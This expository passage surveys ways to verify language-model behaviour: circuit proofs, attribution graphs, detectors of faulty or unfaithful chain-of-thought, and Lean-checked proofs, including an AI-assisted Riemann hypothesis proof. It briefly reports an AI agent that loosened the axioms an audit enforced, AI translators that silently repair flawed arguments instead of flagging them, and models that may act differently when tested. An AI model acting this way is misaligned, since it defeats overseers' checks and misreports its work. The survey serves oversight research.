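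A second guarantee is that the circuit's output stays close to the network's when the removed components are patched with any values that some input in the region could produce. Circuits found by patching in zeros or averages met this requirement in 33–63% of cases. The proven circuits always met it, but took between 3 and 90 minutes each.

The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. Testing components one at a time isn't enough to establish this. Suppose a network adds x₂, x₁ and x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 otherwise. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing one copy changes the output when x₁ is 1, so each copy looks necessary, but removing both changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm leaves no such removable group in the circuit if it checks both kinds of robustness together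 and certain conditions on the patched values hold. None of their experiments involved a language model, and they acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

Agreement at the output also doesn't show that an explanation describes the intermediate steps correctly. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for checking these steps. Each step of the explanation must match the corresponding part of the network, and so must each sequence of steps from the start, since small errors can accumulate. Replacing part of the network with its explanation must also leave the final answer unchanged.

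Palumbo and colleagues' example was a two-layer transformer that decides whether ten conditions on up to five true-or-false variables can all hold at once. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, and the second tries out possible assignments, of which there are at most 32. They checked the axioms on test data and calculated confidence intervals for the error rates. Their results therefore apply to formulas drawn at random from the same source as the test data, whereas the compact proofs for Max-of-K guarantee a minimum accuracy over every input.

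### A verified circuit in a model the size of GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, changed the models themselves so that a solver could handle them. The tasks are simple. In one, the model has to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how it began, and in the other it has to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Somani set out to prove four properties of a circuit for each task:

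- **Functional equivalence:** on every prompt in a declared set, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- **Invariance:** changes that are irrelevant to the task never alter the choice.
- **Edge necessity:** deleting any one connection in the circuit alters the choice for at least one prompt.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

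The first model had about 8,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 128 possible inputs per task. Somani verified all four properties for a quotation circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. Running the circuits on all 128 inputs would have been enough to establish functional equivalence, but not robustness, which covers infinitely many perturbations.

Even at this size, the result depended on the training run. The model replaced LayerNorm with a function made of linear pieces. When Somani trained the same design again, the verifier returned "unknown" for both tasks, because on half the inputs a small perturbation could cross from one piece to another. A model with no normalization passed.

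For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small. It used sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, instead of softmax, and a variant of ReLU instead of the usual smooth activation function. During further training, Somani gradually replaced the standard deviation in each of the 25 LayerNorms with a fixed number, which made it possible to merge the LayerNorms into neighboring matrices. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 0.0087.

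The next step was to look for circuits that the model had already learned. The best one for quotation marks had 17 connections and got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For brackets, the first circuit failed on 9 of 256 new prompts and the next failed on 1. The only bracket circuit without an error had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so checking it instead of the full model would save a verifier little work. Both tasks require the same algorithm, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference must come from how training happened to distribute the computation.

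Query-key products still made the quotation circuit too hard to encode. Somani therefore replaced two of its attention heads with short programs that select positions by a fixed rule based on which tokens appear where. The selection is constant for a given prompt, so the attention scores no longer contain products of unknowns.

Retraining the whole model around these programs produced correct answers that no longer depended on the programs. This was partly because the model already had a backup route. Before the retraining, it was still correct on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts with both original heads deleted. In the final version, Somani trained only the matrices through which the programs read from and write to the residual stream. Deleting the programs then gives exactly the same result before and after training, so the training can't have created another way around them.

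One of the programs was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, from the embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program, and from the program to the logits. Somani verified all four properties on the 1,280 prompts in 66.61 seconds. The solver spent no measurable time searching because, once a prompt is given, the program's selection and the case of every activation function are known, and the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions.

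Robustness can be calculated from the two tokens' logits and output weights. If the chosen token's logit exceeds its rival's by m, and the absolute differences between their output weights add up to w, then changing every number in the stream by ε can reduce the lead by at most εw. The choice therefore stays the same whenever ε is below m/w. For example, a lead of 3 and a total difference of 150 give a limit of 0.02. The lowest limit for any of the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015.

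The other three properties come from working through the listed prompts one by one, so the larger proof is an exhaustive trace of a small circuit on a short list of inputs. A solver is more useful when it has to search. In a separate experiment, Somani fitted a short program to a circuit for quotation marks, and the program matched every example in the dataset. The solver then found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program and a small network imitating the circuit made different choices.

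### Does the proof apply to the model people use?

Somani states that the result doesn't verify the unmodified model. It also doesn't verify the whole modified model, because the proof concerns a circuit from which Somani removed all other connections, while in the complete model every head and MLP can affect the logits. The complete model made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts, but this was measured in ordinary floating-point runs, not proved. The choice is only between two quotation marks, so the model might give a third token a higher probability than either. The guarantee covers only the declared prompts, and the solver found a short artificial input outside that set on which the circuit fails.

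One way to close the gap is to give people the modified model, just as a provider could serve the integer model that Sable's proofs cover. However, the proof covers only one choice between two tokens, and the modified model is worse at predicting text. Its final version had a perplexity of 25.6, compared with about 23.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Somani didn't test the effect on other tasks.

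The alternative is to prove that the modified and original models agree. Hadad and colleagues' method of joining two networks could express that claim, but the verifier would then have to encode the original model too, including the softmax, LayerNorm and query-key products that the modifications were meant to eliminate.

When a model is changed so that it can be verified, the results therefore apply to the changed model and help users only if they switch to it. For unmodified language models, the closest results are Zhang and colleagues' certificates for GPT-2, which cover regions too small to contain a second prompt and rely partly on estimated errors. Qwen3-32B has about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

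## Interpretability traces and what they leave out

Interpretability researchers have been able to study commercial models as well as GPT-2 because they don't try to prove their results. They describe the trace of a single run in terms people can read, and accept that parts of the description will be wrong or missing.

### From neurons to features

A trace is exact but hard to read, partly because a single MLP neuron (one of the numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrices) often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect this happens because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses each neuron for many concepts. They call this superposition.

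Circuit tracing replaces the model's neurons with units that are easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the version Anthropic developed for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. The transcoder has millions of units, called features, but training penalizes activity, so only a few are active at any token. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as the word "digital" or a number that ends in 6.

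In Anthropic's design, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error is 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error is 21.7%.

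Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" that only roughly copies the original. For the research model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original continued correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound, because those in one layer distort the input to the next.

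### An exact copy for one prompt

If a copy's output differs from the original model's on half the prompts, the copy is unreliable evidence of how the original handles any one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt they study, making two changes to the copy.

The local replacement model adds a constant error term to make up for whatever the transcoder missed. If one entry of an MLP's output was 5.0 in the original run and the transcoder's features add up to 4.2, the error term is 0.8. With these terms, every activation and logit matches the original run exactly.

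The second is to hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, along with the numbers that the normalization steps divide by. This makes both operations linear, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the prompt's embeddings and from error terms. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of s, and w combines all the fixed linear paths from s to t. A feature that receives 2.0 from one source, −0.5 from another and 0.3 from an error term has an input of 1.8, and becomes active if that is above its threshold.

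An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between nodes. The nodes are the active features, the embeddings, the error terms and the most probable output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain where the errors came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It scores every node by its influence on the output along all possible paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This usually removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behavior explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

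| Part of the method | Status for the prompt under study |
|---|---|
| Activations and logits of the local replacement model | Exact |
| Each feature's input as a sum of contributions | Exact while attention and normalization stay fixed |
| Attention weights | Copied from the run, unexplained |
| Error terms | Exact in value, unexplained |
| Graph after pruning | Approximate |
| Labels and groups | Human judgment |
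| Effect of changing a feature | A prediction that needs testing |

The last row matters because two networks can match on one run and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but becomes less accurate away from that point. In the example above, the constant 0.8 was right for the original run, but the true error may be different if someone changes a feature.

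### Testing a graph against the model

One graph describes how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features combine the last digits, 6 and 9, into a sum that ends in 5, while others estimate the size of the answer. Together they give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6 and ran the original model with the change. Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9 and the correct tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

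A broader test on 20 prompts compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked every effect correctly. Another test applied the same change to the original and local replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, and the effects differed even more in size than in direction.

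These experiments are also easier to pass than they look. They too hold attention fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the weights, and the experiments mainly test the knock-on effects further along. To change the model's answer, the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of switching them off, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

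### Limits that the developers report

The most serious limitation Ameisen and colleagues list is that their graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why Haiku attended to that word, though the reason is presumably that it followed an earlier "Aunt". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but omits the step that identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers found many prompts for which this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

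Error nodes can hide just as much. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders do worst on unusual text like this, and an auditor looking for dangerous behavior would want to examine such prompts. Graphs of ordinary sentences have gaps too. In the research model's graph for a sentence about arranging interviews by telephone, 61% of the influence on the output started at the words of the prompt and the other 39% started at error nodes.

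A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Haiku, for example, has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off. But those features appear in the graph only if the researcher already suspects they matter and adds them.

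Features often don't line up with the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Labels can also be wrong. Judging from example texts, the researchers took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of the situations in which a model might refuse a request.

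Pruned graphs also take considerable time to read, and each covers only one prompt. The researchers mostly failed to interpret the weights that connect features across all prompts, partly because many large weights link features that are never active together. A transcoder can also compute the right values through different steps from the original model's. When the research model completed an analogy with "Denmark", a transcoder trained separately for each layer showed a long chain of features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model does work through such a chain.

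### Tracing every feature in a layer

Researchers usually trace only features that look interesting. Tracing all of them might close some of these gaps. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, tried this for one layer of Geneformer. Geneformer is a transformer but not a language model. Its tokens are genes, and it represents the state of a cell.

Kendiukhov used a sparse autoencoder, which is related to a transcoder but rewrites activations as features instead of imitating an MLP. The program tested the 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough. It set each one to zero in turn and measured how all the features at layers 6, 11 and 17 changed across 20 cells. It recorded an edge if the effect was consistent and the effect size (Cohen's d) was above 0.5, meaning that the average change was more than half a standard deviation.

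The exhaustive run produced 1,393,850 edges, 27 times as many as the 52,116 from an earlier study that traced 30 selected features. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the exhaustive run traced 135 times as many features but measured three later layers instead of twelve and used a tenth as many cells. An edge means only that one feature's measured effect on another was large enough to pass a threshold. It doesn't show how the effect travels through the layers in between, and the count excludes every effect below the threshold.

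The earlier study chose its features from those with a known biological meaning. Of the 20 features with the most edges in the exhaustive run, eight have no known meaning, so the earlier study could not have chosen them.

This map shows only the effects of removing one feature at a time. Kendiukhov also removed features in groups and found that their effects overlap. Removing two features together had, on average, 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. The effect of removing a group therefore can't be predicted from single removals alone. Tracing the 4,065 features one by one took 17.7 hours. At the same rate, tracing all 8.3 million pairs would take about four years, and tracing all 11 billion groups of three would take more than 5,000 years.

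### How much of the network does one prediction use?

Readable explanations would be easier to find if each prediction depended on only a small part of the network. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They treated each model as a graph whose edges carry information, for example from one position to another through an attention head. They kept only the edges carrying the largest vectors, set the rest to zero, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's.

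The researchers measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the full and reduced models' token probabilities. If the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reduced one gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. Across 5,000 passages from Wikipedia, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the researchers kept more edges. If a few edges accounted for nearly all of the model's output, the error would have dropped quickly and then leveled off.

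Computation density is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 if the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and lower if a small part of the network is enough to remove most of the error. Most passages were near the middle of the scale, but the spread was wide. One passage, on the history of mathematics in economics, had a density of 0.8. It broke off after "Then", so almost anything could follow. Rare words also needed more of the network than common ones. Passages that were dense for one model tended to be dense for the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.48.

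In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does/do". They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Because these are the model's own neurons, the method uses no transcoder and has no error nodes.

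The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues compared the logits of two verb forms on one grammatical task, whereas Kervadec and colleagues tried to reproduce the probabilities of the whole vocabulary on general text. In OLMo2-7B, one of the models in the density study, about 30% of the edges were enough to recover the most probable token, but reproducing all the probabilities took many more. Kervadec and colleagues' figures may also be too high, because large vectors aren't necessarily important and setting edges to zero can put a network in a state it would not normally reach.

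This suggests that small circuits can support verification of narrow specifications, such as the choice between two quotation marks in Somani's solver proof. A specification covering everything the model might write next would probably involve much of the network.

Small sets of neurons aren't necessarily easy to understand. When Arora and colleagues counted connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness on the verb task. To explain how Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they used a program that found 257 relevant neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the neurons for "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. This supports the descriptions, but their explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons.

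### Spotting wrong reasoning steps

Attribution graphs might be useful even if nobody can read them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026, first posted in October 2025) tests whether a program can detect from a graph that a model has just made a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve problems step by step. For each step, they computed an attribution graph at the last token and summarized it in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they were active, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labeled examples to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

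The problems were arithmetic expressions, logical expressions made of "true" and "false", and GSM8K word problems. The table gives the classifier's AUROC as a percentage. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Tested on | Best comparison method | Same task | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on logic | Trained on GSM8K |
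|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | – | 69.6 | 55.1 |
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | – | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 | 44.4 | – |

The classifier beat every comparison method when trained and tested on the same task, including methods that use the output probabilities or the raw activations. It transferred poorly to other tasks. Training on all three tasks together brought the scores back to 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K, so one classifier can learn to detect several kinds of error when trained on examples of each.

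Even with a score of 92.5, catching most errors would mean raising many false alarms, because wrong steps are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or 120 in every 10,000. To catch 95% of them, the classifier would also have to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would raise about 3,800 alarms, of which about 114 would be real errors, and it would still miss six errors. On GSM8K, it would have to flag 80% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the errors.

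Zhao and colleagues then repaired the mistake in two cases. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and ended up with 105. The graph for the wrong step contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue from there, it added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. This is good evidence that those features contributed to those errors, though two repairs don't show how often the approach would work.

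### Why a classifier doesn't prove a step correct

A proof that a step is correct would have to rule out every way the step could be wrong. The classifier has only learned which graphs tended to go with errors in its training data, and no theorem connects the shape of a graph to the correctness of a calculation. The classifier also passes some wrong steps as correct, so it isn't sound.

Zhao and colleagues' analysis suggests that a better threshold wouldn't solve this. When they projected the graph statistics onto two dimensions, the wrong steps clustered inside the area occupied by correct ones, so many mistakes look like normal computation. The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks, which means that one that works on familiar problems may fail unnoticed on new ones.

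The labels are uncertain too. For arithmetic and logic, the researchers kept a label only if a larger language model and a program both produced it. For GSM8K, they used the language model alone. In a check on arithmetic and logic, the language model's labels matched those of human annotators 84% of the time. Most of the mismatches were on steps after a first mistake, and the researchers later removed those steps from the data.

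A calculator can check an arithmetic step far more reliably than any classifier. Graph-based checking is more interesting for tasks that have no such test, but reliable labels are also harder to obtain for those tasks. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive for routine checking and present it as a tool for studying how models fail.

### Comparing written reasoning with the computation

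A model's written reasoning can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. BEAVER's tests on reasoning models compared the reasoning with the answers that could follow it, while *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning with attribution graphs.

Tracing every token of a long text takes too much memory, so the program traces only a few in each sentence. It picks tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain and where a different token would change what comes next. A neural network condenses the resulting graph for each sentence into a list of numbers. The program makes a second list for each sentence from the model's hidden states as the model processes the text. It then compares the two lists for each sentence, and checks whether the sentences relate to one another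 in the same way in both sets of lists. The program treats a poor match as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The detector correctly classified between 69% and 78% of the reasoning texts across four datasets of logic, factual, math and biology questions. A language model that judged only the text scored between 53% and 74%. Zhao and colleagues' method, adapted to this task, scored 68% and 63% on two of the datasets and ran out of memory on the other two.

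This comparison is less direct than it sounds because the numbers that represent the written reasoning also come from inside the model. The detector learned to match the two series from labeled examples, so a large distance between them isn't an independent measurement of dishonesty. Annotators labeled the examples by looking for observable signs, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer already chosen. There is no record of the model's true reasons to check these labels against, so the accuracy figures measure how often the detector agrees with the annotators.

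## From a verified computation to a true conclusion

Even a complete explanation of a trace would only describe how a model reached its answer, not whether the answer is true. Checking the answer is sometimes much easier than explaining the trace.

### A verified wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model "What is 17 × 24?" and it replies "418". After the digit 4, the model gave the token "1" a logit of 12 and the token "0" a logit of 11, so "1" was about 2.7 times as probable and greedy decoding picked it. The server proves cryptographically that every multiplication, rounding step and table lookup was correct. All the checks succeed because the model computed exactly what its weights prescribe, but the answer is wrong, since 17 × 24 is 408. The error comes from the weights, which the proof takes as given.

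To get from the trace to the truth of an answer, one needs another premise:

1. Asked the question q, the model gives the answer a.
2. For every question in a set that includes q, the model's answer is true.
3. Therefore, a is true.

A trace proves the first line. The second is a claim about every input, and its specification is that the model's answer is true. A theorem about average accuracy can't replace it, because a model that is right on 95% of questions may still be wrong on q.

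We can prove that a language model's answers are correct only if mathematics defines the right answers and a proof can cover all the questions. The 8,100 two-digit multiplications, asked in one fixed wording, meet both conditions, so such a proof can exist for them if the model gets every one right.

Lines 1 and 2 together prove line 3, so once the trace exists, proving line 2 can't be easier than proving the answer. This is a logical obstacle for harder questions. If a model replied "yes" when asked whether an open conjecture holds, a proof that it was reliable on that question would also prove the conjecture. For a question about a country's capital, the proof would also need facts about the country, which arithmetic on the weights can't supply.

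The premise is easy to prove for a system that shows an answer only after a separate, sound checker has accepted it. But the guarantee then comes from the checker and would hold whichever network produced the answer.

### Checking the answer instead

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a model outputs 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051, one multiplication confirms it, whether the model searched for the factors, memorized them in training or guessed.

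Mathematical proofs can have the same advantage if they are written in a formal language. Checking such a proof means exhaustively tracing an argument instead of a network. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, adds that this normally takes a computer because there are so many steps.

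Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone applies that function to a proof of a different statement, the types don't match and Lean rejects the attempted proof.

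A small program called the kernel makes these checks. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's users consider a proof valid only after the kernel accepts it. The kernel gets only the finished proof and the definitions it relies on, so it makes no difference whether a mathematician or a language model wrote them.

### Seventeen million lines without a trace

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page note that doesn't contain the proof.

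A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. The certification answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a week earlier for judging Lean proofs, especially those written by AI:

| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
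|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

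The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks on university servers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every file, and an independently written kernel called nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also ran nanoda on the whole proof, which took less than 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

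None of these checks used Claude's weights or a record of its activations. A full trace could have proved that Claude wrote the 17 million lines, but not that they were correct, and once the kernels had accepted them, it no longer mattered how Claude had found them.

The certification didn't require anyone to understand the proof either, so mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could explain why. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI, that reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them.

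The code contains a condition meant to express a geometric property, but it is defined as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen, a critic, objected that this makes part of the proof empty and concluded that the code proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. In reply, Schiller (2026) compiled the code, which took 52 hours, and confirmed in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that the proof uses this condition.

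But the conclusion doesn't follow, as Schiller shows with an example. A certificate contains the trivial fact "True" and a proof that 5 = 2 + 3. A theorem that takes the proof from the certificate is valid, even though "True" contributes nothing. A sound kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules, whether or not the intermediate steps mean anything to a mathematician.

Schiller notes that such a check could also fail if the statement is wrong, if code bypasses the kernel, or if the kernel or the surrounding tools have a defect. Kernel defects are a practical concern because AI models became good at finding them in 2026. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) links to reports on two sets of soundness bugs from August and describes a new kernel called con-leche. Claude wrote the kernel under human supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction.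 The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent.

The checkers that accepted the Riemann proof included con-leche and con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust. A compiler bug that affected one would be unlikely to affect the other.

### Is it the statement people meant?

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem appears to translate as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

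People would discover this mistake when they failed to prove the statement. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of test problems for AI provers, describes theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. For example, one can validly prove anything about a number that is both below and above zero, because no such number exists.

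An unproved assumption can also become part of the statement. If a proof needs a fact B that nobody has established, its author can state the theorem as "if B, then A". B won't appear in Lean's list of axioms, because it is a condition of the theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes using AI agents to formalize a result from quantum complexity theory. It notes that other checks and mathematical review have to catch such conditions. During that project, one agent loosened the list of permitted axioms that the automatic audit enforced. Another audit detected the change 14 minutes later.

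Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the result that readers care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem had been verified.

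The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually easy case. Its formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition of the zeta function comes from an earlier project, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which also used the theory it formalized to prove a classical theorem about primes. A faulty definition would probably have caused problems in that proof.

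Other statements are much harder to inspect. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it.

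The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with potentially malicious ones and recommends the tool comparator for both. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. This prevents a prover from changing the theorem, but the trusted person still has to write the statement correctly.

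### Checking the steps a model writes down

Formal checking can also cover the reasoning that leads up to an answer. Suppose the model that answered "418" had written:

1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 4 = 68
3. 340 + 68 = 418

Lean can prove the first two lines but not the third, so the check locates the mistake. For less regular text, an AI model first has to translate each step into Lean, and the translation may not be faithful.

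Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true theorem. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong at x = 0, where it gives −1 instead of 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check confirmed that the theorem was true, even though the argument the chatbot had been asked to translate was wrong.

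This can easily happen when an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem counts as success, which favors repairing a faulty step over reporting it. Bastounis and colleagues also compared an OpenAI paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code released alongside it. To bound m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest theorem in the code uses m + 5. The researchers argue that the Lean code establishes the main theorem without verifying every step as written in the paper, not that the paper is wrong.

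A checker can reduce this problem by keeping to the original argument. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents software in which AI agents translate a statistics paper's own proof step by step. Separate agents write and review the code, and they compare each statement with the paper before trying to prove it. If a step relies on something unproved, the software lists it as a condition. Wang tested the software on the uncorrected versions of three published papers, and in each it found the error at the step identified in the correction.

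Even with a perfect translation, Lean would check only the model's written reasoning. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the size of the answer. If Haiku wrote "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1", Lean could confirm that arithmetic, but it couldn't show that Haiku had used it. Zhao and colleagues' graph-based checks examine the computation itself, but they don't provide a proof.

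Valid steps prove a mathematical theorem whatever the network was doing when it wrote them. The network's computation matters more when someone uses the reasoning to predict what the model will do next. In Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, models often had a high risk of writing insecure code even after the code in their reasoning had passed the detector. A formal check of the reasoning would miss the same risk unless it also covered the final answer.

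### What would prove that a plan is safe?

The conclusion "this plan is safe" has no ready-made formal statement. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to state and prove one using three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of violating it stays below a stated limit.

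Suppose an AI system proposes running a pump for eight minutes to add water to a tank that holds 100 liters and contains 60. In the world model, the pump adds at most 4 liters per minute, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. The tank will contain at most 60 + 8 × 4 = 92 liters, so the plan is safe in this model. This conclusion doesn't depend on what kind of AI system proposed the plan, or why.

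The case for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the world model, including ones nobody thought of, while tests cover only the situations someone has tried. A very capable system may act in situations nobody foresaw, and it might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Human experts also don't have to trust the system that writes the proof, since they can run a simple program to check it.

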